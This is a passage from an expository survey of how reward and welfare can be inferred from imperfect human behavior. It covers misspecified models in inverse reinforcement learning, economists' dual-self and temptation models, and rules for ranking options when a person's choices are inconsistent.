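Theorems 8 and 9 show that this is a general problem. Theorem 8 applies if the agent's discounting differs from exponential discounting at any delay that could arise. There is then an episodic environment in which every reward function has a rival that produces the same behavior but has a different optimal policy under exponential discounting. Theorem 9 extends this to nearly all episodic environments. For it to apply, the agent's actions must affect her chance of reaching at least one state before the end, and the two kinds of discounting must give the next step different weights. The gym agent gives that step a weight of 1/2, so the theorem covers every γ except 1/2. Both theorems also apply to resolute agents, and to a helper who switches between any two discount functions that differ in these ways.

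An observer could reject the rival explanation of the naive agent's behavior, that the agent enjoys buying a gym membership, because few people do. The rival explanation of the sophisticated agent's behavior, that she has no interest in gyms, is harder to dismiss. Someone with no interest and someone who would love to be fit but knows she won't go both walk past the gym. The theorems concern behavior in one environment, so observing behavior in a second might help. If a gym offered memberships with a binding commitment to exercise, the sophisticated agent would probably sign up, while someone with no interest in gyms would not.

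### When the observer has the wrong model

Skalse and Abate asked in 2023 which mistakes a learner can make about the behavioral model and still infer the right reward function. The learner assumes model f, but the behavior comes from model g. With unlimited data, the learner infers a reward function that would produce the observed behavior if f were true. Skalse and Abate call f robust to g if this reward function is always equivalent to the true one. Two reward functions are equivalent by their lenient standard if they have the same optimal policies, and by their strict standard if they rank all policies the same way.

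| Assumed model | Errors it survives by the lenient standard | Errors it survives by the strict standard |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if every action has some chance and the best actions have the highest | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

The Boltzmann model does fairly well by the lenient standard. The woman's errors don't have to follow the exponential formula, as long as she chooses the better lunch more often than the worse one. If she prefers the cafe and goes there on six days out of ten, the learner will get her preference right. But if she gives in at the shop window on eight days out of ten, she falls outside the set. Because the theorem is an "if and only if", the learner is then not guaranteed to get her preference right.

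None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor, γ, or wrong dynamics, even by the lenient standard. Skalse and Abate found the result about discounting surprising, because researchers usually choose γ somewhat arbitrarily and it's often hard to tell afterwards which γ a person used. But the theorem requires exactly the same optimal policies, and they supposed a nearly correct γ would give nearly correct results.

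Potential shaping shows why this might not be so. Suppose the woman at the corner has her original rewards and γ = 0.89, so she values walking on at 8.9 and the donut at 6. The learner assumes γ = 0.9. One reward function that fits her behavior gives −900.1 for the walk, 1,010 for the meal and 1,000 for going home from the cafe door. At the learner's 0.9, this makes walking on worth 8.9, which matches her actual value. At her real 0.89, it makes walking on worth −1.2, so a helper who used this reward function with the correct discount factor would bring her a donut. Her behavior doesn't rule out such an extreme solution, though a learner designed to favor small numbers would avoid it.

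Their 2024 paper measures error as a distance between reward functions instead of using the yes-or-no standard. It gives exact conditions under which the error stays below any chosen threshold, and concludes that "very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function".

### A more optimistic result

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a much more hopeful conclusion. In their setup, the reward has parameters θ, and the learner picks the θ that makes the observed actions most likely under its model of the person. They measure the error in that model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model's action probabilities match the person's and grows as the two differ more. They measure the error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred θ and the true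 one.

The paper's first result is that a nearly correct model can still lead to large errors when actions are continuous. For any data set and any level of model error above zero, there is a possible person whose behavior stays within that level of the model in every state, yet the learner's squared error about her is more than half the largest possible. In the paper's example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and θ represents whether she prefers low numbers or high ones. The learner sees her choose 1 and infers that θ is close to 1. But people with θ near 0 might follow the model everywhere except in a tiny interval around 1, which they are a billion times more likely to choose from than the model predicts. If the interval is narrow enough, they still almost never choose from it, so the model is almost perfect. The one observed choice happens to fall in that interval, so the learner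 infers a θ close to 1 when the true θ is near 0.

Hong and colleagues point out that this person's bias has to sit exactly on the actions the learner happened to see, which would be a strange coincidence. So they look for conditions that exclude her. The main one is *strong log-concavity*, which requires the logarithm of an action's probability to curve downward by at least some amount c as θ varies. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward for chocolate must never make her switch to vanilla. They also assume that a single θ fits best. Then

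expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between model and person

where the average covers the states the person actually visits. Halving the divergence halves the bound, so work on better models of people should pay off. The condition can fail in ordinary cases, though. On one small grid, going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6 but not in between.

They also bound the divergence for particular biases. For a person who overweights the near future, the bound is proportional to the difference between her discount factor and the assumed one, but the constant can be huge. With five actions, rewards up to 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the bound is 500. In their gridworld, θ lies between 1 and 4, so the squared error can never exceed 9, and the theorem is uninformative unless c is above roughly 110.

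The experimental results are more encouraging than these numbers. In the gridworld, a simulated person could cross dangerous ground to a goal worth 3 or settle for a nearby waypoint worth 1. Some simulated people underestimated how often they would slip, and others were short-sighted. The learner assumed noisy optimality and inferred the goal's worth. In all three layouts, small divergences led to small errors. The same happened in Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a pad, where the learner inferred the pad's location.

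Hong and colleagues then collected games from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate these players. As they moved the learner's model of the player from near-optimal play towards this imitation, the learner's estimate of the pad's position steadily improved.

Each of these experiments had only one unknown number, such as the position of the pad, which removes the ambiguity that potential shaping creates. The experimenters also knew the right answer, because they had told the players where to land. The biases they tested at low strength were small departures from the assumed model, but frequent lapses are large ones. Suppose the woman prefers the cafe strongly enough that the Boltzmann model predicts donuts on two days out of ten, but she eats them on eight. The divergence is then about 0.83, and the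 inferred preference for donuts is as strong as her actual preference for the cafe. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees a small error only when the model is nearly right.

### Why the two groups disagree

Skalse and Abate object to measuring error by squared distance. Doubling every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but the original and doubled reward functions can be arbitrarily far apart. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for a donut are very close together but lead to opposite choices. Their measure, STARC, first removes shaping and redistribution by replacing each reward function with its smallest equivalent. It then scales both to length 1 and halves the distance between them. The result is 0 when the two rank all policies alike and 1 when they rank them in opposite order.

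They also object that a single best-fitting reward function rarely exists in practice, and that nobody has shown when strong log-concavity should hold. Hong and colleagues acknowledge most of these objections. They measured the reward error as distance in θ because a helper may use the reward in a new environment, and some environments would magnify even a tiny error.

Squared distance is a sensible measure of error for the position of a landing pad, where being off by a tenth of the screen means the same thing everywhere, but much less so for an arbitrary table of rewards. So both groups can be right. Better models of human error will probably improve the answer if an observer has already reduced the problem to a few meaningful unknowns, but otherwise a slightly wrong model can produce a badly wrong reward function. That reduction requires assumptions about what people could plausibly care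 about, which are normative assumptions of the kind the impossibility theorem shows are necessary.

Simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021) suggest that the damage also occurs outside contrived cases. Inference was far worse when the learner wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality than when it knew the type of irrationality. In one gridworld, a short-sighted agent heads for a reward at the bottom because the reward at the top is beyond its planning horizon. The learner takes this as evidence that the top reward isn't much better.

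### Rewards that transfer, and experts who err

Recent work has made the guarantees more practical. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* resolves the shaping ambiguity by having the analyst fix something about the reward in advance, such as setting it to zero for doing nothing in every state. For the woman at the cafe door, setting "go home" to zero would select the original column of the table. The paper then bounds the errors from limited data and imperfect function fitting, but not the error from a wrong behavioral model. Any behavior that gives every action some probability fits the maximum-entropy model under some reward function, so the method always returns an answer, and a good fit is no evidence that the method has found the person's own reward.

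*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers a different gap in the observer's knowledge. It assumes an AI system that chooses optimally and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where observers have watched it. The observers see how well each outcome scores, but they don't know the system's internal model of how causes produce those effects. In one example, the system chooses between two treatments, and then meets patients taking another drug that holds their blood pressure fixed. The observations are compatible with the system expecting the second treatment to score anywhere from 0.4 worse to 0.8 better than the first, on a scale from −1 to 1. Observers therefore can't tell which treatment it will choose for these patients, even though it chooses optimally and they know what it is trying to achieve.

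Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also choose the environments in which the expert gives demonstrations. Their algorithm cycles through the available environments until it has a rough estimate of the reward, then collects demonstrations where they would be most informative. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with. After n rounds, the loss from acting on the inferred reward across the available environments is roughly proportional to 1/n. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert acts optimally apart from a known degree of randomness.

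If the expert falls short of this, the guarantee still holds, but with an extra error proportional to the value she loses through her mistakes. That error is small for a skilled operator guiding a robot arm and large for the woman who keeps giving in at the shop window.

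## Models of a planner in conflict with an impulsive self

A model with one reward function and random errors poorly describes a woman who eats donuts on eight days out of ten and regrets it each time. Economists' *dual-self models* instead give her two objectives and a rule for resolving conflicts between them. In these models, she might pay to have the donuts kept out of reach, which an ordinary rational shopper would have no reason to do because she could simply leave them alone. The models differ in how the two objectives interact, and so in which choices would reveal them.

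### A planner and a series of doers

*An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (Shefrin and Thaler, 1978) describes a person as a small organization. Each period has its own *doer*, who controls that period's spending and cares only about the satisfaction Z it brings. A single *planner* cares about the satisfaction of all the doers, represented by a function V(Z₁, Z₂, …, Z_T). Without restraint, the first doer would borrow against all her future income and spend it at once, leaving nothing for later doers.

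The planner can keep the doer from overspending with a rule that removes options, such as a ban on borrowing or an annuity that pays a fixed amount each period. The planner can also leave the doer free to choose but make spending less enjoyable, which Shefrin and Thaler compare to guilt. Enough guilt makes the doer stop spending sooner, but the person gets less pleasure from the money she does spend. A strict rule avoids that loss, but it is inflexible and often needs someone else to enforce it.

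In this model, the person's welfare is V, the planner's ranking. People's acceptance of restrictions that can't help them under standard theory is evidence for a planner. Shefrin and Thaler's example is the Christmas club, a popular savings scheme that for many years paid no interest. They also predict that workers who join a compulsory pension plan won't reduce their other saving by the full amount they save through the plan. One study they cite found that members of pension plans saved more in other ways than non-members did, but a reanalysis of the same data found no significant difference. Both results fit the prediction, but Shefrin and Thaler acknowledge that keen savers may also be more likely to take jobs with pensions, which could explain the results too.

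Thaler and Shefrin (1981) published the model in a journal, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) listed it among Thaler's contributions when he won the economics prize.

### Why a shorter menu can be better

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, manage without a second self. Their decision-maker has one consistent set of preferences, but these are preferences over menus. In the morning she chooses a restaurant, and at lunchtime she chooses a meal from what it serves. A menu A is worth

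U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where x and y each range over everything on the menu. The function u is her *commitment ranking*, which is how she ranks meals when each is the only thing available. The function v measures how tempting they are. At lunch she picks the meal with the highest u + v, and she pays a cost of self-control equal to the gap in v between the most tempting meal and the one she picks.

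Suppose the cafe meal has u = 4 and v = 0, and the donut has u = 0. The table shows what each menu is worth to her for two levels of temptation.

| Menu | Donut has v = 3 | Donut has v = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cafe meal only | 4 | 4 |
| Both | 1 (she eats the cafe meal) | 0 (she eats the donut) |
| Donut only | 0 | 0 |

Removing the donut helps her in both columns. In the first, she would have resisted it, but resisting would have lowered her utility by 3. In the second, she would have given in. Someone who felt no temptation would value a menu by its best item, and so would never gain from losing an option.

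Her lunches alone reveal only the sum u + v. In the first column, the sum is 4 for the cafe meal and 3 for the donut, so her lunches look like those of a woman who mildly prefers the cafe meal and isn't tempted by donuts. Her choice of restaurant separates the two functions. If she were offered a binding lottery between the cafe meal and a donut instead of the full menu, she would be indifferent when the chance of the cafe meal was one in four, because the lottery would then be worth 0.25 × 4 = 1, the same as the full menu. The temptation therefore takes away three quarters of what the cafe meal is worth to her over the donut.

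Gul and Pesendorfer prove in general that if she sometimes resists temptation, her preferences over menus determine u and v up to a common change of scale and added constants, so it makes sense to compare the strength of a temptation with the strength of a goal. If she never resists, the two functions can be rescaled independently, and the comparison is meaningless.

One of the several axioms the proof needs, *set betweenness*, requires that if she likes menu A at least as much as menu B, she likes the combined menu no more than A and no less than B. Gul and Pesendorfer point out that this could fail if temptations accumulate, so that a long menu wears her down more than either short one would. They also assume that a meal she doesn't choose can make her worse off but never better off. The whole approach depends on her choosing the restaurant with a clear head. Lecture notes from Columbia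 University say the key point of the model is that temptation affects choices from menus but not choices between them.

Welfare is measured by U, so removing the donut plainly makes her better off. Robert Strotz had proposed a different account in 1955, in which a person's tastes change between morning and lunchtime. In his account, removing the donut makes the lunchtime self worse off, so it can never be a clear improvement. The two accounts predict exactly the same choices for someone who always gives in, so we can't tell from her choices which account is right about her welfare.

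### Two selves with the same tastes

Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, keep the two selves but give them the same tastes. A new short-run self makes the decision in each period and cares only about that period. The long-run self cares about every period and can change what the short-run self does, but doing so reduces utility. In the simplest version, the reduction is c times the gap in immediate utility between the best available option and the one the person takes.

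This is enough to reverse a person's choice. Suppose she is offered either one extra unit of consumption in the next period or two units in the period after that. Neither option affects the present, so the short-run self is indifferent and she chooses as the long-run self would. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, and utility that rises one for one with consumption, she compares 0.9 with 2 × 0.81 = 1.62 and waits. If one unit is available now and two in the next period, waiting is worth 1.8 − c, so she takes the single unit whenever c is more than 0.8.

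In the model, self-control costs are also easy to mistake for impatience. Under Fudenberg and Levine's assumptions about saving, a person with all her wealth at hand saves the fraction δ / (1 + c(1 − δ)) of it each period. With δ = 0.95 and c = 2, she saves about 86%. A less patient person with δ = 0.86 and no self-control problem would also save 86%.

We can tell the two people apart by how much they save when there is nothing to buy. Fudenberg and Levine imagine that people go to a bank, where nothing is for sale, decide there how much to save, and then take some pocket cash to a nightclub. In the bank, the first person faces no temptation and saves 95%, while the second still saves 86%. The model predicts that people who ration their cash this way will spend all of a small windfall they receive at the nightclub, but save most of one paid into their account.

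But other theories make the same predictions. In *quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, a common simplification of hyperbolic discounting, a person multiplies the value of everything after the present by an extra factor β. Fudenberg and Levine show that when β = 1/(1 + c), this model predicts the same saving at the bank and the same response to the windfall. For example, c = 2 and β = 1/3 give the same predictions. The same behavior could therefore come from a patient person who finds restraint hard or from someone who at each moment undervalues the future.

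Fudenberg and Levine (2012), in *Timing and Self-Control*, found that a completely short-sighted short-run self makes the model's predictions too sensitive to timing, including to added periods in which nothing happens. Letting the short-run self look a little way ahead solves this problem, but the analyst must then decide how far. In their 2006 paper, they also argued that the cost of self-control should rise more than proportionally, because people resist temptation less well when their minds are busy with another task. Such a cost violates one of the axioms behind Gul and Pesendorfer's proof.

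### When a cue takes over

In all the models so far, a person can resist temptation with effort, so even her lapses are evidence of how much she values things. *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2004) allows for lapses that provide no such evidence. The decision-maker is usually in a "cold" mode, where she weighs all the consequences of her options. A cue can switch her into a "hot" mode, where she takes the drug whatever her preferences are. Past use makes her more sensitive to cues. She knows this, so in the cold mode she may avoid places where she might encounter them or enter a clinic.

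The model judges her welfare by the preferences she acts on in the cold mode. *Addiction, Cognition, and the Visceral Brain* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2002), which presents an earlier version of the theory, says that a cue changes how the brain represents the decision but not the underlying preferences. This resembles the separation between "wanting" and cognitive desire, although the economic model doesn't depend on any particular brain circuit.

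Suppose the shop window puts the woman into the hot mode on a fraction p of days, and she chooses a donut on a fraction q of the remaining days. She then eats donuts on p + (1 − p)q of all days. The observed 80% could mean that p = 0.8 and q = 0, in which case she never chooses a donut in the cold mode, but it could also mean that p = 0 and q = 0.8, or that p = 0.6 and q = 0.5. Covering the window on random days would reveal q, if the observer again assumes that a curtain doesn't change her tastes. Her efforts to avoid the street are also evidence, since in the model she makes them in the cold mode.

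### Kale now, kale tomorrow

Economists built these models to explain and predict behavior. In *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, Peysakhovich (2019) asked whether a computer could use such a model to infer the objectives of both the planner and the impulsive self from a person's behavior.

His example is a dieter choosing between a kale smoothie and a donut. *System 1*, the fast and automatic one, values kale at 0 and the donut at 1. *System 2*, the slow and deliberate one, values kale at 1 and the donut at −1. Behavior comes from system 2's reward minus a control cost, which is ψ (psi) for each unit of system 1 reward that the person gives up. If she is about to eat, then

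- the donut is worth −1, with no control cost
- kale is worth 1 − ψ

so she chooses kale if ψ is at most 2.

Now suppose she chooses today what she will eat tomorrow. The two systems have daily discount factors γ₁ and γ₂, with γ₁ smaller. The donut is worth −γ₂ and kale is worth γ₂ − ψγ₁, so she chooses kale if ψ is at most 2γ₂/γ₁. With γ₁ = 0.6 and γ₂ = 0.99, the limit rises from 2 to 3.3. Anyone with ψ between these numbers will order kale for tomorrow and eat a donut today. If ψ = 5, she needs two days' notice to order kale, which raises the limit to about 5.4.

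In a sequence of decisions, how much system 1 reward she gives up by stepping away from a donut depends on what would have happened next. Peysakhovich considers two ways to account for this. In the *naive* version, the control cost is calculated as if system 1 will determine all her actions from the next step onwards. In the *sophisticated* version, it takes into account what she will actually do.

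He explains the difference with an example in which a person can stop or go at each of two points, and gets a donut only by going at both. Suppose she would stop at the second point, at some control cost. In the sophisticated version, stopping at the first point has no control cost, since she was never going to reach the donut. In the naive version it has one, because the cost is calculated as if going would have led to a donut.

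Peysakhovich tested both the sophisticated and the naive agent on a grid containing one donut and one kale smoothie, with ψ = 5 and the discount factors above. From the starting corner, system 1's best plan is to take the donut, and system 2's is to take the shortest route to the kale. Both simulated agents instead detoured around the donut on their way to the kale. The sophisticated agent passed one step from the donut, while the naive agent stayed much farther away. An ordinary rational agent who wanted kale would have no reason to make such a detour.

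### Recovering two rewards

Peysakhovich's algorithm infers the rewards by searching for how much each system must value each item to make the data most likely. For each guess, it computes the resulting behavior with a version of a standard planning method that tracks the two systems' values separately because they discount differently. It then applies the Boltzmann formula to get the probability of every step in the data. The search is slow because each guess requires solving the whole planning problem again. Methods that improved the guess little by little got stuck on poor answers, so he used a broader search.

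The data were 50 simulated walks from every possible starting square, with very little randomness in the choices. Every learner received the true discount factors.

Ordinary IRL inferred that both kinds of agent liked donuts. An agent that starts next to the donut eats it, and a model with a single reward function can fit that behavior only by giving the donut a positive value. A helper who relied on this result would bring the agent a donut rather than nothing, which is the worse choice by system 2's standard.

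When the algorithm used the correct dual-system model, it found that only system 1 valued the donut. When it used the wrong version, the sophisticated model still got the order of preferences right on data from naive agents, but the naive model made the same kind of mistake as ordinary IRL on data from sophisticated agents. Peysakhovich thinks the naive version is psychologically more plausible, but calls the choice between them an open empirical question. So a learner can have plenty of data and a correct model of a person's two systems and how each discounts, and still get the person's preferences wrong because it makes the wrong assumption about how the systems anticipate each other.

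These tests used data simulated from the model itself, so they show that the calculation works if people make decisions the way the model assumes, but not that anyone does.

### What keeps the two rewards apart

Peysakhovich's result depends heavily on its assumptions, as his equations show. The sophisticated agent acts to maximize V₂ + ψV₁, where V₁ and V₂ are the two systems' discounted totals. If both systems discounted at the same rate, this would equal the discounted total of a single reward, r₂ + ψr₁. An ordinary rational agent with that reward would behave identically, so observing behavior could not reveal a second system. Even with different rates, ψ and the size of r₁ matter only through their product, so doubling one and halving the other would not change the agent's behavior.

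The two rewards can therefore be separated here because their discount rates differ. Take a sophisticated dieter with ψ = 2.5. For an immediate choice, the combined value of kale minus that of the donut is 2 − 2.5 = −0.5. For tomorrow, the difference is 0.99 × 2 − 0.6 × 2.5 = 0.48. An observer who knows the discount factors and can estimate both differences from how often she chooses each snack can solve two equations in two unknowns and correctly infer that system 2 prefers kale by 2. But if the observer wrongly believes that γ₁ is 0.8, the same equations give 4.6. The reversal still rules out a single exponential discounter with fixed tastes, but the estimated strength of each desire depends on γ₁, which Peysakhovich supplied to his learners and which nobody can look up for a real dieter.

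The naive agent creates a different problem. Peysakhovich notes that it behaves exactly like a rational agent who discounts at γ₂ and has the reward

r(s, a) = r₂(s, a) − ψ × (system 1 reward forgone by taking action a in state s)

This agent might simply be rational and dislike walking away from donuts. Ordinary IRL failed in the tests because its reward function could assign values only to the two snacks. If the function could also have assigned values to individual steps, ordinary IRL would have fitted the behavior perfectly without a second system. Restricting rewards to outcomes is reasonable when the outcomes are snacks, but some people really like or dislike parts of a journey.

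Commitment choices add evidence that walks on a grid can't provide. If she pays to have the donut removed from tomorrow's menu, the theory that she has one set of tastes and no trouble acting on them becomes less plausible. It isn't refuted, since she might dislike the smell or be trying to impress a friend. The impossibility theorem still applies, because choosing a menu is also behavior. But menu choices add a moment when many people would agree that she is thinking clearly.

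An observer learns much less when someone refuses commitment. Peysakhovich considers whether his dieter would pay today to make kale available tomorrow alongside a donut. If ψ is more than 2, she knows she would eat the donut anyway, so she pays nothing, however much system 2 values kale. A naive hyperbolic discounter also refuses to pay for restrictions, because she doesn't expect to need them. *Commitments and Weak Resolve* (Kopylov and Noor, 2016) adds a third reason. Its model has three periods instead of two, and in the middle one a person can begin to doubt whether her goals are worth the effort. She may then refuse a commitment she would have wanted earlier, and give in later. Someone who turns down a binding diet plan might therefore feel no temptation, expect the plan to fail, not foresee being tempted, or be doubting her goals only briefly.

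Kőszegi and Rabin (2007) are more optimistic, arguing that with suitable extra assumptions, choices can reveal both what people want and how they fail to get it. The models above support this, and people would often accept the assumptions as true of themselves. But each model requires a different one, such as that the person is not tempted in the morning, that a cue does not change tastes, or that the difference in discounting is known.

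### Whether the planner deserves the last word

Even if a helper could perfectly separate the planner's reward from the impulsive self's, it would still have to decide which to serve. All these models give priority to the planner or something like it. But plans can be rigid or mistaken, and an impulse may serve an interest that the plan leaves out.

Shefrin and Thaler saw part of this difficulty. They describe a man who at three in the afternoon prefers fish for dinner, but at dinnertime prefers meat. If he shops at three, buying fish is rational only if the earlier preferences are "judged in some sense to be 'right,'" and his change of mind doesn't show that they are. They contrast him with a man who always orders too much in restaurants because he is hungry and the kitchen smells good, and who knows he would order the right amount by telephone at three o'clock. They give the planner authority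 when the person himself recognizes the other preference as a bias. This is sensible, but it relies on his opinion of his behavior as well as the behavior itself, and it can give the wrong answer when he judges himself too harshly.

The planner's methods can also leave people worse off in particular cases. Shefrin and Thaler say that a good personal rule should be simple and have no exceptions, because exceptions give the doer something to argue about. They mention students who turned down subsidized loans at 3% interest, even though they could have put the money in a savings account and made a guaranteed profit. Shefrin and Thaler explain this as a rule against borrowing, which may well be worth having overall. An observer who mistook the rule for a preference would wrongly conclude that the students didn't want the profit.

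Fudenberg and Levine have a better answer to the charge of rigidity. Their long-run self has no separate ideals and wants only to serve the future short-run selves, so the pleasure of a donut counts in full and the only reason not to eat it is the harm it does later. This rules out a joyless planner, but it also leaves out people whose goals aren't about their own later enjoyment, such as someone who is vegetarian for the sake of animals. Gul and Pesendorfer's formula can represent such a person, since u and v may differ in any way. But in their formula, temptation can lower welfare and never raise it. When someone gives in and eats the donut, the two v terms cancel, leaving u(donut), so satisfying the craving adds nothing to the value she already gave the donut in the morning.

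Bernheim and Rangel claim only that drug use among people with an addiction is "frequently" a mistake. In their model, someone who chooses a drug or a donut in the cold mode really prefers it, so the man who plans to keep small bags of Doritos in the house may really want them.

Peysakhovich prefers dual-system models in one respect: they make it clear whether an intervention helps, while hyperbolic models leave open which day's self should count. He adds that this holds only if system 2's reward is the person's true one. There is good reason to doubt that it always is, because research cited in his conclusion suggests that people often cooperate because system 1 has learned "social heuristics", while system 2 works out what would pay best. If that is right, a helper who served only system 2 would treat a person's spontaneous generosity as a lapse and help her overcome it.

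## Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices without a full psychological model

Dual-self models can recover a planner's goals only if the analyst makes the right assumptions about how the planner and the impulsive self interact. Some economists try to judge what is good for a person without such a model. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) define what is better for a person directly by what that person chooses. They make no claim about any objective behind the choices, and where the choices conflict, they leave open which option is better.

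### A rule that never overrules a choice

In their framework, a choice situation consists of the set of available options and an *ancillary condition*, a feature of the circumstances that may affect what a person picks but that a helper should ignore when judging the result. Examples of ancillary conditions are the order in which a menu lists the options, which option is the default, and when she chooses. Option x is better than option y, written x P* y, if she never chooses y when x is also available.

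Suppose an office kitchen offers fruit, donuts and rice cakes for Tuesday's break. A woman picks fruit over a donut if she orders on Monday, but a donut over fruit if she chooses on Tuesday. On either day, she picks both fruit and donuts over rice cakes. So fruit and donuts are both better for her than rice cakes, but neither is better than the other.

We can measure the ambiguity in money. Suppose that on Monday she would pay up to $1 to have fruit instead of a donut, and on Tuesday up to $2 to have a donut instead of fruit. If the kitchen swaps her donut for fruit and pays her more than $2, she is clearly better off. If it makes the swap and charges her more than $1, she is clearly worse off. Between those amounts, the effect on her welfare is ambiguous.

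Bernheim and Rangel suggest deciding whether a feature belongs to an option by asking whether it stays the same when another person takes over the decision. The color of a car does, so it belongs to the option, but the time at which she chooses does not. They therefore reject treating "fruit chosen on Monday" and "fruit chosen on Tuesday" as different options, which would make her choices consistent. A helper could provide neither, since any fruit the helper picked would be fruit chosen by somebody else, and her own choices would then offer no guidance. Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger as part of the experience, not as an ancillary condition, so her choices may not conflict if she was simply hungrier on Tuesday than on Monday. The analyst has to decide whether hunger or the sight of the donuts made the difference, and can't tell from the two choices alone.

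P* can leave some pairs of options unranked, but it never ranks options in a circle. Suppose it ranked fruit above donuts, donuts above rice cakes, and rice cakes above fruit. Then she couldn't choose anything from a menu of all three, because each snack would have a better one beside it. Since she does choose something, there can be no such circle. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that P* makes finer distinctions than any other rule that never overrules a choice.

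When her inconsistencies are small, the results are close to those of standard theory. When they are large, the rule may rank very few options. Suppose a quasi-hyperbolic discounter multiplies the value of everything after today by 0.95 and otherwise hardly discounts. Bernheim and Rangel's theorem implies that if two rewards are both 30 days away, one is better for her only if it is worth about 4.4 times as much as the other. This is because someone could design a series of offers in which she would repeatedly give up the larger reward for a smaller one a day sooner. Foreseeing this, she would commit to the smaller reward at the start. Bernheim and Rangel accept that the rule may help with short-term procrastination but not with retirement saving.

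### Discarding mistakes

An analyst can fill a gap by ignoring some choices. Ignoring Tuesday's choice ranks fruit above a donut, and ignoring Monday's reverses the ranking. Monday's choice may be the better guide because she is then far enough from the donuts to avoid a lapse of self-control. But she may also think about donuts too abstractly on Monday, and properly appreciate one only when it is in front of her. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that an analyst cannot determine which choice to ignore from choice patterns alone.

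Letting her decide which choice should stand doesn't settle the dispute either. She would have to decide on Monday or earlier, so this would be another choice made in advance, and the dispute is about how much weight such choices deserve. Adding a further choice to settle that one would raise the same problem.

Bernheim and Rangel would discard a choice if there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options. They call the choice a mistake if it contradicts choices she makes without that misunderstanding. Their example is American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that traffic comes from the right. An analyst can disregard that choice without a theory of the visitors' deeper values.

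The donut is a harder case. For addiction, Bernheim and Rangel argue that cues disrupt the brain's forecasts of reward, so choices made near those cues are based on bad information. But a woman who can see both snacks and knows how each will taste and how she will feel afterwards hasn't misunderstood anything, however strongly she "wants" the donut. Discarding her choice would require the further normative assumption that this kind of "wanting" shouldn't count.

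### Assuming a particular kind of error

In *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, Rubinstein and Salant (2012) aim to rank more options than P* can. They assume that a person has one underlying ranking, which irrelevant circumstances distort. A *distortion function* lists, for each possible underlying ranking, all the rankings she might display. An underlying ranking remains a candidate if its list includes every ranking she has displayed.

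In one of their examples, with snacks in place of letters, a kitchen always lists its snacks alphabetically, as apple, bagel and cake. On Mondays a man takes cake whenever there is some, and otherwise an apple. On Fridays he takes an apple whenever there is one, and otherwise cake. So P* doesn't rank apple against cake. Suppose, though, that he is *satisficing*, meaning he goes down the list and takes the first thing that is good enough, or the best thing available if nothing is. What counts as good enough may change from day to day. On Mondays he passes over the apple and takes the cake, so he must prefer cake. On Fridays he takes the apple, which shows only that it was good enough. The only ranking that fits his choices on both days is cake, apple, bagel.

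An assumption about errors can even overturn a comparison on which all of someone's answers agree. In another of Rubinstein and Salant's examples, a person ranks four options as c, b, a, d on one occasion and d, b, a, c on another, putting b above a both times. But suppose that whenever he reverses two options, he also reverses the order of everything between them in his underlying ranking. Then only two underlying rankings fit his answers, and both put a above b: c, a, b, d and d, a, b, c.

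These conclusions depend on the assumed error being right. If the man is giving in to a craving for cake on Mondays, we would infer from the same record that he prefers apples. Data can rule out some assumptions, because certain sets of answers fit no underlying ranking, but several assumptions can fit the same data and imply different preferences. A distortion function plays the same role as the planner in the impossibility theorem, so an analyst who allowed every possible distortion could infer nothing.

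*Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) models a person who overlooks some options but picks the best of those she notices. The only assumption about her attention is that removing an option she hasn't noticed doesn't change what she notices. So if she chooses a muffin when fruit is available, but something else when the fruit is removed, she must have noticed the fruit and preferred the muffin.

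For example, suppose a cafe has muffins and fruit at one counter and donuts at another. A customer looks only at the counter with more kinds of food, or at the donut counter if both have the same number. When everything is in stock, she takes a muffin. When only the fruit runs out, she takes a donut, although there are still muffins. When only the muffins run out, she also takes a donut. Masatlioglu and colleagues' method correctly implies that she prefers muffins to fruit, and it implies nothing about donuts. But by Bernheim and Rangel's rule, donuts are better for her than fruit, because she never takes fruit when donuts are available. Yet she never looked at fruit and donuts together, and she may like fruit more.

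Masatlioglu and colleagues also give an example in which their method reveals the exact opposite of P*. Bernheim and Rangel could avoid such errors by discarding choices from menus that the customer misperceived, but they would need separate evidence of what she saw. The method in *Revealed Attention* infers what she saw from her choices, but it assumes that removing items she hasn't noticed doesn't change what she notices. This assumption can fail, since clearing unnoticed clutter from a shelf may draw her eye to something else. The method is also designed to detect inattention rather than temptation. If she sees both the fruit and the donut and takes the donut on impulse, the model treats the donut as her preference.

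### People whose choices stay the same

Many data sets show each person choosing only once, so an analyst can't tell who would have chosen differently under other conditions. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, address this by comparing groups. In their example, an internet company wants to use its customers' data, and 40% of customers give permission when they must opt in, compared with 65% when permission is the default and they must opt out to refuse.

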